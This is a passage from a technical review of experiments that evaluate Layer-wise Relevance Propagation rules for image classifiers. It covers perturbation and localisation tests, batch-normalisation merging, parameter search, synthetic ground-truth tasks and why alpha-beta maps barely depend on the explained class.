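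The unit of removal explains part of the conflict. Pixel flipping never adds up the relevance of neighbouring pixels, so the alternating signs that ruined the patch totals of LRP-0 cannot cancel. The table also contains direct evidence that the unit matters. Epsilon at 0.5 beats the composite by 12.63 to 14.83 with single pixels, but the composite wins by 5.01 to 5.69 with patches, using the same maps of the same images. The patch test also follows the curve to the end, so patch size may not be the only cause of the reversal.

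Ignoring the sign of relevance should hurt a map that marks negative evidence correctly. In the small network, LRP-0 gives x2 the largest absolute relevance, so a test that ignores the sign would remove x2 first, and the output would rise from 1 to 9. But ignoring the sign can help a map whose signs alternate from pixel to pixel, because large values of either sign mark places where the network responds strongly, and absolute values don't cancel when added. The patch test in *Playing the Network Backward* also adds up absolute values, which may be why the epsilon rule still beat sensitivity analysis there.

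The value of ε probably matters as well, because a large ε damps many of the neurons that produce the alternating pattern. The search selected ε = 1, the second-largest candidate, which fits this explanation. But Gibaru and Nyiri didn't test a positive ε, and *Playing the Network Backward* has no results for ε = 0, so nobody has measured how much of the difference comes from ε.

The two results are therefore compatible. LRP-0 can be nearly useless for ranking patches by their signed totals while the epsilon rule with ε = 1 picks out single pixels well by absolute relevance. Running both versions of the test with several values of ε, including zero, would show which difference matters most. Until then, researchers who rely on the epsilon rule for VGG-16 can cite the pixel-flipping result only if they also read their own maps pixel by pixel and ignore sign. If they add up signed relevance over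 regions, Gibaru and Nyiri's result is the closer match.

### Raising β and lowering γ on newer networks

Binder and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet test images to vary the parameters on three newer classifiers: the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and EfficientNetV2-S, and the transformer SwinV2-T. On all three, the most-relevant-first curve fell more slowly when β was too high or γ was too low.

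A γ that is too low for one model can be much higher than the value used for another. For a photograph of a tricycle, Binder and colleagues present a SwinV2-T map with γ = 10 as an example of too small a value and one with γ = 1,000 as suitable. Montavon's tutorial uses 0.25 on VGG-16. One likely reason for the difference is that hidden values in SwinV2-T can be negative, which makes it easier for a small γ to leave a denominator close to zero.

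Both trends point toward α1β0, but they don't show that it is best, because the sweeps compare suitable values with extreme ones. On VGG-16, β = 0 and β = 1 tied.

### Merging batch normalisation first

Networks such as ResNet-50 contain batch normalisation layers, and the map can change depending on whether LRP treats these as separate layers. An analyst has to resolve this before comparing any rules. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues describe how to remove the layers without changing what the network computes in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*.

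Once training is over, batch normalisation does the same simple calculation for every image. It subtracts a stored mean μ from each value, divides by a stored standard deviation s, multiplies by a learned number g and adds a learned constant c. If it directly follows a convolutional or fully connected layer with weights w and bias b, a single layer can do the work of both:

new weights = (g / s) · w

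new bias = (g / s) · (b − μ) + c

Suppose a neuron has contributions of 6 and −2 and a bias of 1, and is followed by batch normalisation with μ = 3, s = 2, g = 1 and c = 0. The pre-activation of 5 becomes (5 − 3)/2 = 1. Merging the two layers gives a neuron with contributions of 3 and −1 and a bias of −1, which also add up to 1. If the output's relevance is 1 and α2β1 counts biases among the contributions, the inputs receive 3.43 and −2 when the layers are separate, and 2 and −0.5 when they are merged. The input with the negative contribution receives four times as much negative relevance when the layers are separate, although the two networks give the same output for every image.

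LRP-0 gives 3 and −1 either way, because it follows the gradient, which depends only on the function the network computes. The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules split relevance again at each layer, so their results depend on how the programmer divided the function into layers. Merging gives different implementations a common form, which makes their maps comparable but doesn't prove that the merged map is right.

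DenseNet-121 needs an extra step because no single preceding layer can absorb its batch normalisation layers, which receive values from several earlier blocks and come before a ReLU. Pahde and colleagues first swap the batch normalisation with the ReLU, adjusting the threshold at which the ReLU switches on, and then merge the batch normalisation into the convolutional layer that follows.

They measured the effect on images from 50 ImageNet classes by blurring regions from the most relevant down. The table gives the AOPC before and after merging, and higher is better:

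| Network | α1β0 | Composite with α2β1 | Composite of epsilon and α1β0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.33 |

Merging helped most on DenseNet-121, where the score for α1β0 doubled, and made no difference on ResNet-18. On EfficientNet-B0 it lowered the score of the α2β1 composite by almost a third, which Pahde and colleagues take as a sign that α2β1 is poorly suited to that network. For EfficientNet-B0, α2β1 appears to be the best of the three choices without merging but the worst with it. Anyone comparing rules on such a network should therefore report whether they merged these layers.

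After merging, the α2β1 composite scored slightly higher than α1β0 on three of the four networks. This result and the tie on VGG-16 suggest that β = 1 is usually not too high for this kind of test, although it can be for a particular network.

### Searching for parameters

Since no single setting works everywhere, Pahde and colleagues propose choosing the parameters by search. They divided the layers of VGG-13, a smaller relative of VGG-16, into four groups: the first three convolutional layers, the middle four, the last three, and the fully connected layers. Each group could use a γ of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 10, and they tried all 1,296 combinations with and without merging.

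High values of γ in the first three layers gave better results in the perturbation test. They also gave sparser maps with more relevance on the object, because favouring positive contributions near the pixels removes noise. Merging changed which γ in these layers scored best in the perturbation test, so searching for γ before merging may give the wrong value. For the other groups of layers, the best γ depended more on the measure, and the single best combination differed for each measure.

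In *Playing the Network Backward*, the best gamma setting for VGG-16 also depended on the measure. Selecting by perturbation tests gave γ = 0.1 in every layer, the lowest value available, while selecting by agreement with object outlines gave the composite with γ = 0.25. These perturbation tests relied mainly on flipping single pixels, whereas Pahde and colleagues blurred regions and found that a high γ was best in layers near the input. The networks also differ, but the contrast fits the pattern in the conflicting epsilon results, where maps that keep fine detail of both signs score better on single-pixel tests and smoother maps score better on patch tests.

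A search also needs separate images for choosing the parameters and for reporting the result. Otherwise the winning combination may score highest partly by chance, especially with more than a thousand candidates. For this reason, *Playing the Network Backward* selects parameters on 50 images and tests them on 565 others. However, using separate images can't correct for a test that measures the wrong thing.

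### What the test cannot show

Perturbation tests feed the classifier images unlike any in its training data, such as photographs with squares of noise or thousands of grey dots. The score may fall because the classifier has lost evidence for the class or because the damage itself has disrupted its processing. *Playing the Network Backward* gives this ambiguity as one reason for putting object outlines ahead of perturbation tests in its main results.

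In the 2015 study, Samek and colleagues used a classifier trained on MIT Places for both the MIT Places and SUN397 images. Sensitivity analysis ranked regions better than chance on the MIT Places images, at least for the first removals, but worse than chance on the SUN397 images. They attribute the difference to the SUN397 images lying outside the range of the training data. Squares of random noise might also take images far enough outside that range to reverse a result.

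Using the same photographs for every rule doesn't remove this problem, because each map leads to a different pattern of altered pixels. With a smooth map the altered pixels form one compact area, while with a noisy map they are scattered across the image and form a fine texture to which a convolutional network may react strongly. Part of the difference between two rules in a pixel-flipping test may therefore come from this pattern. Repeating the test with several fills and patch sizes would show whether the ranking of the rules is stable, and the reversal between epsilon and the composite suggests that it often isn't.

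The tests also reveal little about the sign of relevance. On VGG-16, none of the relevance in α1β0 maps is negative, compared with 20% in α2β1 maps, yet both have an ABPC of 0.431. These scores don't show whether a background patch that is blank in one map and blue in the other counted against the class. An analyst can check by removing only that patch and seeing whether the class score rises. The result applies only to the fill used in its place, so it is worth trying more than one.

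An average over 200 photographs doesn't show that the map of any one photograph is reliable. A study that bases a conclusion on a single map, for example in a medical case, would need to run the pixel-removal test on that image.

Finally, a high score doesn't prove that a map explains the chosen class. Gibaru and Nyiri point out that ABPC gives higher scores to maps that cover the object, and that every rule they tested on VGG-16 except LRP-0 ranks the pixels almost identically for the predicted class and the runner-up. A map that only marked the most prominent object could score well without showing why the classifier preferred one class to another.

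## Experiments that compare maps with object outlines and known answers

A localisation test compares the relevance map for an unaltered photograph with an outline or box that a person has drawn around the object. Researchers who use this test assume that the network relies on the object itself to recognise it. Some researchers partly avoid this assumption by building artificial images in which they decide which pixels matter. They can also use these images to check whether a rule gives relevance the correct sign, which they cannot check with outlines on photographs.

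### The bounding-box test behind the advice to mix rules

By 2019 many researchers had started using composites, mostly because the maps looked better. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues were the first to measure the effect of composites, in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019). They tested VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, each labelled with one class, and the shallower CaffeNet on about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC, whose photographs often show several kinds of object. They made maps for the correct class even when the network had predicted another.

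Their basic localisation score is the share of positive relevance that falls inside the object's bounding box:

μ = R_in / R_tot

A large box collects a lot of relevance by chance, so they also report a weighted version,

μ_w = μ · S_tot / S_in

where S_tot is the area of the image and S_in the area of the box. If a box covers a quarter of the image and holds half of the positive relevance, μ is 0.5 and μ_w is 2. A map that spreads relevance evenly always has a μ_w of 1.

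Their composites use LRP-0, or the epsilon rule with a tiny ε, in the fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. Some versions also use the flat rule in the layer that takes the pixels as input.

| Rule | Pascal VOC, μ | Pascal VOC, μ_w | ImageNet, μ | ImageNet, μ_w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite with α2β1 and flat | 0.532 | 2.72 | 0.714 | 1.90 |
| Composite with α1β0 | 0.539 | 2.66 | 0.690 | 1.70 |
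| LRP-0 | 0.480 | 2.13 | 0.632 | 1.35 |
| α2β1 | 0.452 | 1.84 | 0.706 | 1.70 |
| α1β0 | 0.403 | 1.49 | 0.699 | 1.61 |
| Even spread | 0.322 | 1.00 | 0.547 | 1.00 |

(The published table lists α2β1 twice for ImageNet and omits the composite with α2β1 but no flat rule. The entry with a μ_w of 1.80 is probably that composite, so the row above uses the other one.)

On Pascal VOC, the composites perform clearly better than the single rules. Among the single rules, LRP-0 ranks first on Pascal VOC but last on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues give two reasons for this difference. The alpha-beta rules tend to mark every object in an image, regardless of class, which lowers their scores more when there are several objects. VGG-16 is also deeper than CaffeNet, so its LRP-0 maps are noisier.

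The evidence for composites is weaker on ImageNet, where α2β1 in every layer has a higher unweighted score (0.706) than the composite with α1β0 (0.690). The composites do better when the object is small. For boxes that cover at most a quarter of the image, the composite with α2β1 and flat scores 0.397, compared with 0.332 for α2β1 alone and 0.236 for LRP-0. When a box covers more than half of the image, all the rules score well and their scores differ little.

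Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that using a composite matters more than tuning the parameters of a rule. That holds for CaffeNet, where switching from α1β0 alone to the composite with α1β0 raises μ_w by 1.18. On VGG-16 the same switch raises it by only 0.10, less than the 0.20 gained by changing α1β0 to α2β1 inside the composite with the flat rule. The advice to mix rules is therefore well supported for small objects and crowded scenes, but less so for a photograph that one object fills.

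### Outlines instead of boxes

A box around a dog also contains some grass, and relevance on that grass counts as a success. Pixel-level outlines avoid this. Gibaru and Nyiri used them on 200 photographs of cats and dogs, with VGG-16, and measured the share of absolute relevance on the animal:

| Rule | Share on the animal |
|---|---|
| α2β1, corrected | 0.855 |
| α1β0 | 0.816 |
| Alpha-beta with activation-dependent weights | 0.785 |
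| LRP-0 | 0.736 |
| Sinkhorn relevance propagation | 0.642 |
| Random map | 0.577 |

The animals cover about 58% of the area of these photographs, so a random map scores 0.577. Based on these averages, a pixel on the animal has about 4.3 times as much relevance as a background pixel under α2β1, 3.3 times as much under α1β0 and twice as much under LRP-0.

α1β0 and α2β1 had tied in the perturbation test on the same network, but here α2β1 is ahead. LRP-0 also does much better than in that test, where it barely beat a random order. Absolute values can't cancel as the signed patch totals did there, and LRP-0 does place its larger values, of either sign, more often on the animal.

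### The vision transformer and its trade-off

*Playing the Network Backward* reports a localisation test on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each patch as a list of numbers. In its attention layers, each patch receives a weighted average of the values of all patches. The network computes the weights from the image with a softmax.

The ordinary LRP rules don't cover this step, because the attention weights and the values both depend on the image. One solution is to treat the weights as constants and pass relevance only through the values. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (*AttnLRP*, 2024) argue that this ignores part of the computation, and send relevance through the softmax as well. They replace the softmax with its first-order Taylor approximation at the current input. Each input then receives its value times the derivative,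 scaled by the incoming relevance, and the rest goes to a bias term.

For example, scores of 1 and 0 give softmax weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has a relevance of 0.73, the score of 1 receives 0.20, the score of 0 receives nothing, and the remaining 0.53 goes to the bias.

The version of AttnLRP in this comparison uses the gamma rule in the convolutional and linear layers and an ε in the attention layers, so it is not an alternative to the gamma and epsilon rules.

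The test uses 565 images from 50 ImageNet classes, with pixel-level object outlines. The first column of the table gives the share of relevance that falls on the object, where higher is better. Lower is better in the other three columns. The second and third give perturbation scores for flipping the first 20% of pixels and for removing patches. The last gives the largest change in the map when a little noise is added to the image, measured on 200 of the images.

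| Method | On the object | Pixels | Patches | Change under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-plus-epsilon (γ = 2, ε = 0.1) | 0.644 | 6.64 | 4.45 | 0.30 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 4.58 | 0.46 |
| α2β1 (with ε = 0.5) | 0.509 | 6.97 | 4.85 | 0.17 |
| Sharpened alpha-beta | 0.711 | 7.48 | 5.11 | 0.73 |
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 6.03 | 1.29 |

The sharpened variant starts from α2β1 and lowers the temperature τ of the routing game from 1 to 0.4, which gives more weight to the largest contributions. It also reduces the attention weights of patches whose attention scores vary a lot under noise. It places the most relevance on the object but does worse than plain α2β1 in both perturbation tests, and its maps change more than four times as much under noise.

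The gap between gamma-plus-epsilon and α2β1 is weak evidence about the two rules in general, because the values γ = 2 and ε = 0.1 came from a search for good localisation on 50 other images, while the α2β1 setting was fixed in advance. The sharpened variant, which came from the same kind of search, shows how much tuning can change an alpha-beta rule's results.

Settings found by searching on one dataset might only suit that dataset. To check this, *Playing the Network Backward* applies the sharpened variant with unchanged settings to 2,743 image-class pairs from Pascal VOC, while retuning all the competing methods. The variant still scores highest, at 0.459 against 0.413 for the best competitor.

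On VGG-16, a sharpened variant reached 0.685, and the closest competitor was the epsilon rule, with 0.613. This seems to contradict Kohlbrenner and colleagues, who left the epsilon rule out of their table because its results on the same network were identical to those of LRP-0. They used a very small ε, whereas *Playing the Network Backward* chose each method's settings by searching for good localisation. A larger ε may explain part of the difference, as may the switch from boxes to outlines.

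### Why overlap does not prove that a map is right

A classifier can rely on an image's background. Arras and colleagues mention classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and others that report a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. If the network relied on the landscape, a correct map will mark the landscape and so score poorly on localisation.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked for this in their two networks. They filled either the object's bounding box or everything outside it with the average colour, and measured how far the logit of the correct class fell. Covering the object lowered the logit more than covering the rest of the image, most clearly for small objects, where the box took up little of the image. Both networks therefore rely mainly on the object, at least on average.

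However, assuming that a network relies mainly on the object is not enough to justify ranking maps near the top of the scale. Suppose a network draws 80% of its score from a dog and 20% from the lead and the grass. A correct map would score 0.80, while a map that puts 95% of its relevance on the dog would score higher but describe the network less accurately. Nobody knows the correct value for a photograph, so we can't tell whether moving from 0.644 to 0.711 on ViT-B/16 is an improvement.

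The temperature experiments give a reason to doubt that a larger share on the object means a better map. Raising τ from 0.3 to 1, with other settings close to those of the sharpened variant, lowers the share on the object from 0.723 to 0.461. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that the broader maps still focus on the object but also mark surroundings that the network used, and warns that sharper routing can remove this evidence. The sharpened variant's worse perturbation scores are consistent with this warning, although they share the weaknesses of all perturbation scores.

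A low localisation score is more informative than a high one. If the classifier can no longer make the prediction when the object is covered, but the map puts hardly more relevance on the object than a random map does, something is wrong with the map.

### Positive, absolute or squared relevance

Localisation scores also depend on which relevances the researcher counts. Suppose one map assigns relevances of +6 and −4 to the object and +2 to the background, while another assigns +8 to the object and +2 to the background.

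| | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive relevance on the object | 6/8 = 0.75 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Share of absolute relevance on the object | 10/12 = 0.83 | 8/10 = 0.80 |

The second map scores higher on positive relevance and the first on absolute relevance. Neither score suits every purpose. Negative relevance on a cat next to the dog is a sensible part of a map for "dog", but the absolute score counts it as an error. Negative relevance on the dog itself raises the absolute score, even though that part of the dog counted against "dog". For a map with both signs, the positive score at least measures one thing, the location of evidence for the class.

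Whether positive or absolute relevance is counted does not seem to affect the order of the three simplest rules on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues counted positive relevance, and Gibaru and Nyiri counted absolute relevance. Of these rules, both groups found that α2β1 scored highest, followed by α1β0 and then LRP-0.

The pointing game is a cruder score that measures only how often the most relevant pixel lies on the object. On ViT-B/16, KernelSHAP, which gives one value to each of 80 image regions, had the highest hit rate at 96%. All pixels in its top region tie for first place, and the test counted a hit if any of them lay on the object. When *Playing the Network Backward* instead drew one pixel at random from that region, KernelSHAP no longer had the highest hit rate.

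### Questions about artificial scenes

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used computer-generated scenes to control what the network can learn from the background. Each scene shows three to ten simple solids, such as balls and cubes, on a plain grey surface. The network receives the image and a question, for example "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and picks one of 28 answers. Each of the simpler questions is about exactly one object, and the program that drew the scene records which pixels belong to it.

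The researchers tested the network on 39,761 simple questions about 10,000 images. It answered 98.2% of the questions correctly, and they kept only those. Their first score, mass accuracy, is the share of relevance on the target object. For the second, rank accuracy, they counted the target's pixels, took the same number of top-ranked pixels from the map, and calculated what fraction of these lay on the target.

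The target covers 2.6% of the image on average, so this is a far harder test than the pet photographs. The results for LRP were:

- α1β0 in the hidden layers, with the box rule for the pixels, did best, with a mass accuracy of 0.85 and a rank accuracy of 0.72.
- α1β0 in every layer, including the one that reads the pixels, reached 0.80 and 0.69.
- A composite with the epsilon rule in the last three layers was on a par with the best setting or slightly worse.
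- A composite with the epsilon rule in all the fully connected layers was consistently worse.
- The epsilon rule in every layer, with ε = 0.001, performed very poorly.

For comparison, the best variant of Gradient×Input reached 0.43 and 0.31. Merging the batch normalisation layers before the backward pass did not help on this network.

The score of 0.85 is a share of squared relevance rather than relevance itself. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of turning three colour channels into one positive number per pixel, and reported the best one for each method. For LRP's mass accuracy, this was the sum of the squares. Squaring favours maps with a few strong pixels. If one pixel on the target has a relevance of 3 and three background pixels have 1 each, the target holds half of the relevance but three quarters of the squared relevance. The researchers also chose the settings on the same questions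 they used for the results, but this matters less than it would in a small study because there were so many questions and so few settings.

Squaring also removes the signs, so the experiment can't show whether a rule separates evidence for an answer from evidence against it. It therefore doesn't penalize α1β0 for leaving out negative evidence.

The task also favours α1β0 because the question enters the network of Arras and colleagues before the final layers and changes the activations there. The network has already selected the tiny cyan sphere during the forward pass, so a rule that follows the strongest positive contributions will lead back to it. An ordinary image classifier detects the features of all objects in much the same way whatever class the analyst explains, and the class matters only in the last layers. It makes no such selection in a photograph with a dog and a cat, which may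 be why α1β0 did so much worse on Pascal VOC.

Comparing a map with the known answer also assumes that the network solved the task. In one scene, the network misclassified a small yellow ball as brown. The LRP map placed no relevance on the ball and marked a small brown cylinder instead. The map scored zero, even though the cylinder plausibly explains the mistake.

### Circles against squares

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, designed a task with known negative evidence. Each 65-by-65-pixel image contains circular and square frames, drawn as ones on a background of zeros. A convolutional network has to decide which kind covers more pixels. In an explanation of the class "squares", every pixel of a square frame should count in favour, every pixel of a circular frame should count equally against, and the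 background should not count. After training on 450,000 images, the network classified over 99% of new ones correctly.

They compared each map with the correct one by correlation, where 1 means a perfect match up to scale:

| Rule | Correlation with the correct map |
|---|---|
| Composite: LRP-0 in the fully connected layers, α1β0 in the convolutional ones | 0.8–0.9 |
| The same composite with the flat rule in the lowest layers | about 0.7 |
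| LRP-0 | 0.5–0.6 |
| α1β0 | 0.1–0.2 |

These values come from a few example images, but Mamalakis and colleagues report that the composite also ranked first and α1β0 last across many samples.

The result for α1β0 is poor almost entirely because its map doesn't show that one kind of frame counted against the class. The map assigned relevance to the frames and none to the background, so its localisation score would have been perfect. In one of the examples, the squares cover 270 pixels and the circle 180. A map that marked all 450 pixels as equally positive would have a correlation of only 0.19 with the correct map. In the other example, with 342 and 255 pixels, the correlation would be 0.14.

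When the researchers explained a class with a negative logit, α1β0 assigned negative relevance to every frame. The colour in such a map therefore shows the sign of the logit and gives no information about the individual frames.

LRP-0 recovered most of the signs but with more noise than the composite. The small network worked by hand earlier shows how the composite recovers them. LRP-0 in the output layer gives h1 a relevance of 3 and h2 a relevance of −2. If the layer below uses α1β0, h1 passes 2 to x1 and 1 to x3, and h2 passes −0.67 to x1 and −1.33 to x2. The map is (1.33, −1.33, 1.00), and all three signs match the effects of removing the inputs. With α1β0 in both layers, x2 received zero.

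The composite still underestimates the effect of x2. Removing x2 raises the output by 8, and 6 of those 8 come from x2 lowering h1, a negative contribution that α1β0 leaves out. The frames task does not reveal this weakness because its negative evidence consists of whole shapes. The later layers can detect a circle and count it against "squares", so a rule that keeps the signs in those layers is enough. In a photograph, a texture might count against a class by suppressing neurons in the convolutional layers. A composite that uses α1β0 in those layers would omit this evidence, while α2β1 or a moderate γ would keep part of it.

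### When the object has the value zero

The background in the frames task also favours several rules. LRP-0 and α1β0 split relevance according to contributions, so a pixel with the value 0 receives none. In the original images, the pixels with the value 0 are the background, which should receive no relevance.

Mamalakis and colleagues then subtracted 1 from every pixel, which made the frames 0 and the background −1, and adjusted the first-layer biases to keep the network's outputs exactly the same. LRP-0, α1β0 and the composite now assigned no relevance to the bodies of the frames, and most of these maps marked only the pixels around the edges. The composite with the flat rule produced the same map as before, because that rule ignores pixel values. A network trained from scratch on the shifted images gave similar results.

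The same problem can arise in photographs. After the usual preprocessing, a value of zero represents an average colour, so a part of the object in that colour receives almost no relevance if the first layer uses LRP-0, epsilon, gamma or alpha-beta. The box rule avoids this because the limits in its formula shift with the pixel values. This is a better reason to use a special rule in the pixel layer than localisation scores are, since the flat rule raised those scores in some of Kohlbrenner and colleagues' composites and lowered them in others.

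### A known rule is not a known network

All these tests compare a map with the rule that generated the labels, but the map is supposed to explain the network, which may have learned something else. For example, a network could judge the area of a square frame mainly from its corners. A map that marked the corners would then explain the network correctly but get a lower score. Mamalakis and colleagues used an unrealistically large training set so that the network would follow the rule more closely, but they note that it only approximates the rule.

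*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) shows that a network can be highly accurate while its attributions differ from the known answer. The study trains a small network to forecast the three variables of the Lorenz-63 system a short time ahead, and derives reference explanations from the equations. The forecasts reach an R² of 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error, yet the attributions can be furthest from the reference where the network forecasts best. A mismatch there doesn't show whether the explanation method or the network departs from the physics. The study can't rank the rules for an image classifier because it uses three inputs and no images, but mismatches in the experiments with frames and artificial scenes are ambiguous in the same way.

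### What carries over to photographs

A failure in an artificial task carries over to photographs if it follows from the rule's formula, and one clear example is enough to establish such a failure. For example, α1β0 can't produce both positive and negative relevance in a ReLU network of any size, and a contribution-based rule in the first layer can't give relevance to a pixel with the value zero.

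α1β0 ranked best for the questions about scenes and worst for the frames, so the rankings do not carry over between the two studies. The studies differ in whether they scored signs, what the network had to do and how it was designed. Neither task has a background that helps to identify the object, so neither shows what maps a rule produces for a network that, for example, recognises cows partly by the grass.

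Network depth also affects how readable the maps are. LRP-0 gave readable maps for the frames network, which has fewer than ten layers. Mamalakis and colleagues also trained a network almost twice as deep to count atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, in climate simulations. Its LRP-0 maps were too noisy to interpret, while the composite gave clearer maps with strong relevance on the rivers' wind patterns. But this network classified only 62% of the test images correctly, and nobody knows which pixels it should have used. The outlines that experts drew around the rivers could not serve as a correct answer, because the network may have used information from elsewhere.

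The frames experiment is the most direct evidence so far on how to interpret the blue patch of background. It supports reading a negative region as evidence against the class when the composite keeps the signs in the upper layers. It also shows that a lack of blue in an α1β0 map doesn't mean there is no such evidence. The experiment covers only one shallow network and shapes that never overlap, so the removal check on the photograph itself is still needed.

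## Experiments that change the class or the learned weights

A map for "dog" can place nearly all its relevance on the dog without being specific to that class, because the map for "cat" might mark the same pixels. Researchers check for this by changing either the class whose logit starts the backward pass or the network's learned weights, then measuring how much the map changes. Both changes should affect the map, but under the α1β0 rule they affect it too little, for a mathematical reason.

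### Why α1β0 maps barely depend on the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, used α1β0 on VGG-16 to make two maps of one photograph, one for the class "Persian cat" and one for "King Charles spaniel". After scaling both maps to run from 0 to 1, they found a total absolute difference of only 0.0004.

Under α1β0, each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in fractions that are the same for every class, given the same image. The fractions for one layer form a matrix with one row per upper neuron. No entry is negative, and each row sums to 1 if the biases receive no relevance. Multiplying the matrices of several layers gives the fractions for passing relevance down through all of them.

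Suppose every layer has two neurons and uses the same matrix, with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). One class starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and another class starts with all its relevance on the second.

| Layers passed | First class | Second class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
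| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.0024 |

Each layer shrinks the difference to 0.3 of its previous size. The product of the matrices approaches rank one, so its rows become multiples of a single row. Every class then produces the same pattern, multiplied by a number that depends on the class. Scaling the colours to the map's own maximum removes the size of that number, so only its sign remains visible.

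Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix. The matrices must converge to a limit in which every upper neuron passes on some relevance and any two upper neurons share at least one input. Intuitively, an upper neuron's map is a weighted average of its inputs' maps, and these averages differ less from one another than the maps being averaged.

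Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation using random non-negative matrices the same sizes as VGG-16's layers, the patterns agreed to within rounding error after seven multiplications.

Convolutional layers slow the process. A neuron that responds to the top left corner of an image shares no inputs with one that responds to the bottom right, so their patterns can't merge until many layers further down, if at all. Fully connected layers mix all the patterns at once, and in VGG-16 the backward pass goes through three of them before it reaches the convolutional layers.

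### How the other rules compare

To measure convergence in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random numbers and continued the backward pass from there. They repeated this with different random numbers for each of 200 ImageNet photographs and calculated how similar the resulting patterns were at each lower layer. If different random starting values lead to the same pattern, the choice of class can't make much difference either.

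| Rule | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| α1β0 | Converges fastest | Converges |
| α2β1 | Converges | Converges |
| α5β4 | Converges less strongly | Converges considerably |
| LRP-0 | Does not converge | Does not converge |
| Composite of LRP-0 and alpha-beta | Converges only in the convolutional layers | Converges across the whole image |

The α1β0 result does not require a deep network. In a network with only six layers, the median similarity was above 0.999999, where 1 means identical patterns.

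They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using SSIM (structural similarity), a measure that equals 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8.

The theorem doesn't cover α2β1, because its matrices contain negative entries. With rows of (2, −1) and (−1, 2), for example, the difference between two classes would triple at each layer. A rough calculation suggests why α2β1 converges in practice anyway. Suppose a layer has n inputs whose contributions are equal in size and random in sign. Each layer then multiplies the difference between two classes by about

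(α + β) / √n

while the pattern they share keeps its size. With 512 inputs, the factor is 0.04 for α1β0, 0.13 for α2β1 and 0.40 for α5β4. Trained weights are not random, but the order agrees with the measurements.

The same calculation applies to LRP-0, whose effective β varies from neuron to neuron. With random signs, α + β is about √n, so the factor is about 1 and the difference between the classes remains.

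Sixt and colleagues tested the epsilon rule only in this limiting case, but a positive ε probably changes little. It scales all of a neuron's messages by the same factor, which shrinks both the shared pattern and the difference.

The gamma rule should fall between LRP-0 and α1β0. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, its effective β is close to 1/γ, so γ = 1 should behave roughly like α2β1 and γ = 0.25 like α5β4. If so, using gamma in every layer of a deep network would also remove much of the information about the class, and a larger γ would remove it faster. These predictions come from the formula, and an experiment with random starting values could test them directly.

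DeepLIFT provides further evidence that mixing positive and negative relevance preserves information about the class. It did not converge in its usual form, in which the two can influence each other, but it converged when Sixt and colleagues removed that influence.

### What a composite preserves

Composites that use LRP-0 in the fully connected layers keep the class information there. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that convergence began only in the convolutional layers, where the composite switches to the alpha-beta rule. The class could still change how strongly each part of the image appeared in the map, but not which details stood out within that part. If a composite map for "dog" highlights the eyes and the edge of an ear, the map for "cat" may show the same eyes and ear more faintly or in blue.

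That is enough to study which of two animals supported a class, but not which features of the dog's face distinguished it from a cat, because the fine detail is nearly the same for both classes.

ResNet-50 has one fully connected layer, which comes after each feature is averaged over the whole image. The gradient of a class score is therefore the same at every position in the last convolutional layer. That layer has only 7 by 7 positions, so a few convolutions can mix distant parts of the image, and the composite converged almost as if it had used alpha-beta throughout. The bounding-box results that favoured composites may not carry over to networks like ResNet-50, because they came from VGG-16 and CaffeNet, which both have three fully connected layers.

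### The two most likely classes

Gibaru and Nyiri tested real pairs of classes on VGG-16. For each of 50 photographs, they made one map for the predicted class and one for the runner-up, then calculated the rank correlation between the two maps' absolute relevances. The correlation was 1.00 for α1β0 and for the corrected α2β1, and 0.76 for LRP-0.

Taking absolute values loses no information under α1β0, whose maps contain no negative relevance when the logit is positive. Under α2β1, it could hide a change of sign. If two patches have relevances of 3 and −2 for one class and 3 and 2 for another, the second patch changes from evidence against the class to evidence for it, but the correlation between the absolute values is still 1. Because relevance is conserved, the relevances for a class with a positive logit, including the bias share, must add up to a positive number. The whole map is therefore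 unlikely to change sign between two such classes, but a single region still could. The convergence that Sixt and colleagues measured suggests that such changes are small, and comparing signed maps would show whether they are.

The correlation of 0.76 for LRP-0 also needs careful interpretation. Because LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input on this network, a pixel with a value close to zero ranks low in both maps even if the gradients are unrelated. The two classes may also resemble each other. If the network's top two classes are both spaniel breeds, correct maps for them should be similar.

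However, a correlation of 1.00 means the rankings are almost identical. An α1β0 map of VGG-16 can show where the network found strong features, but its pixel ranking can't support a claim about why the network preferred the first class to the second.

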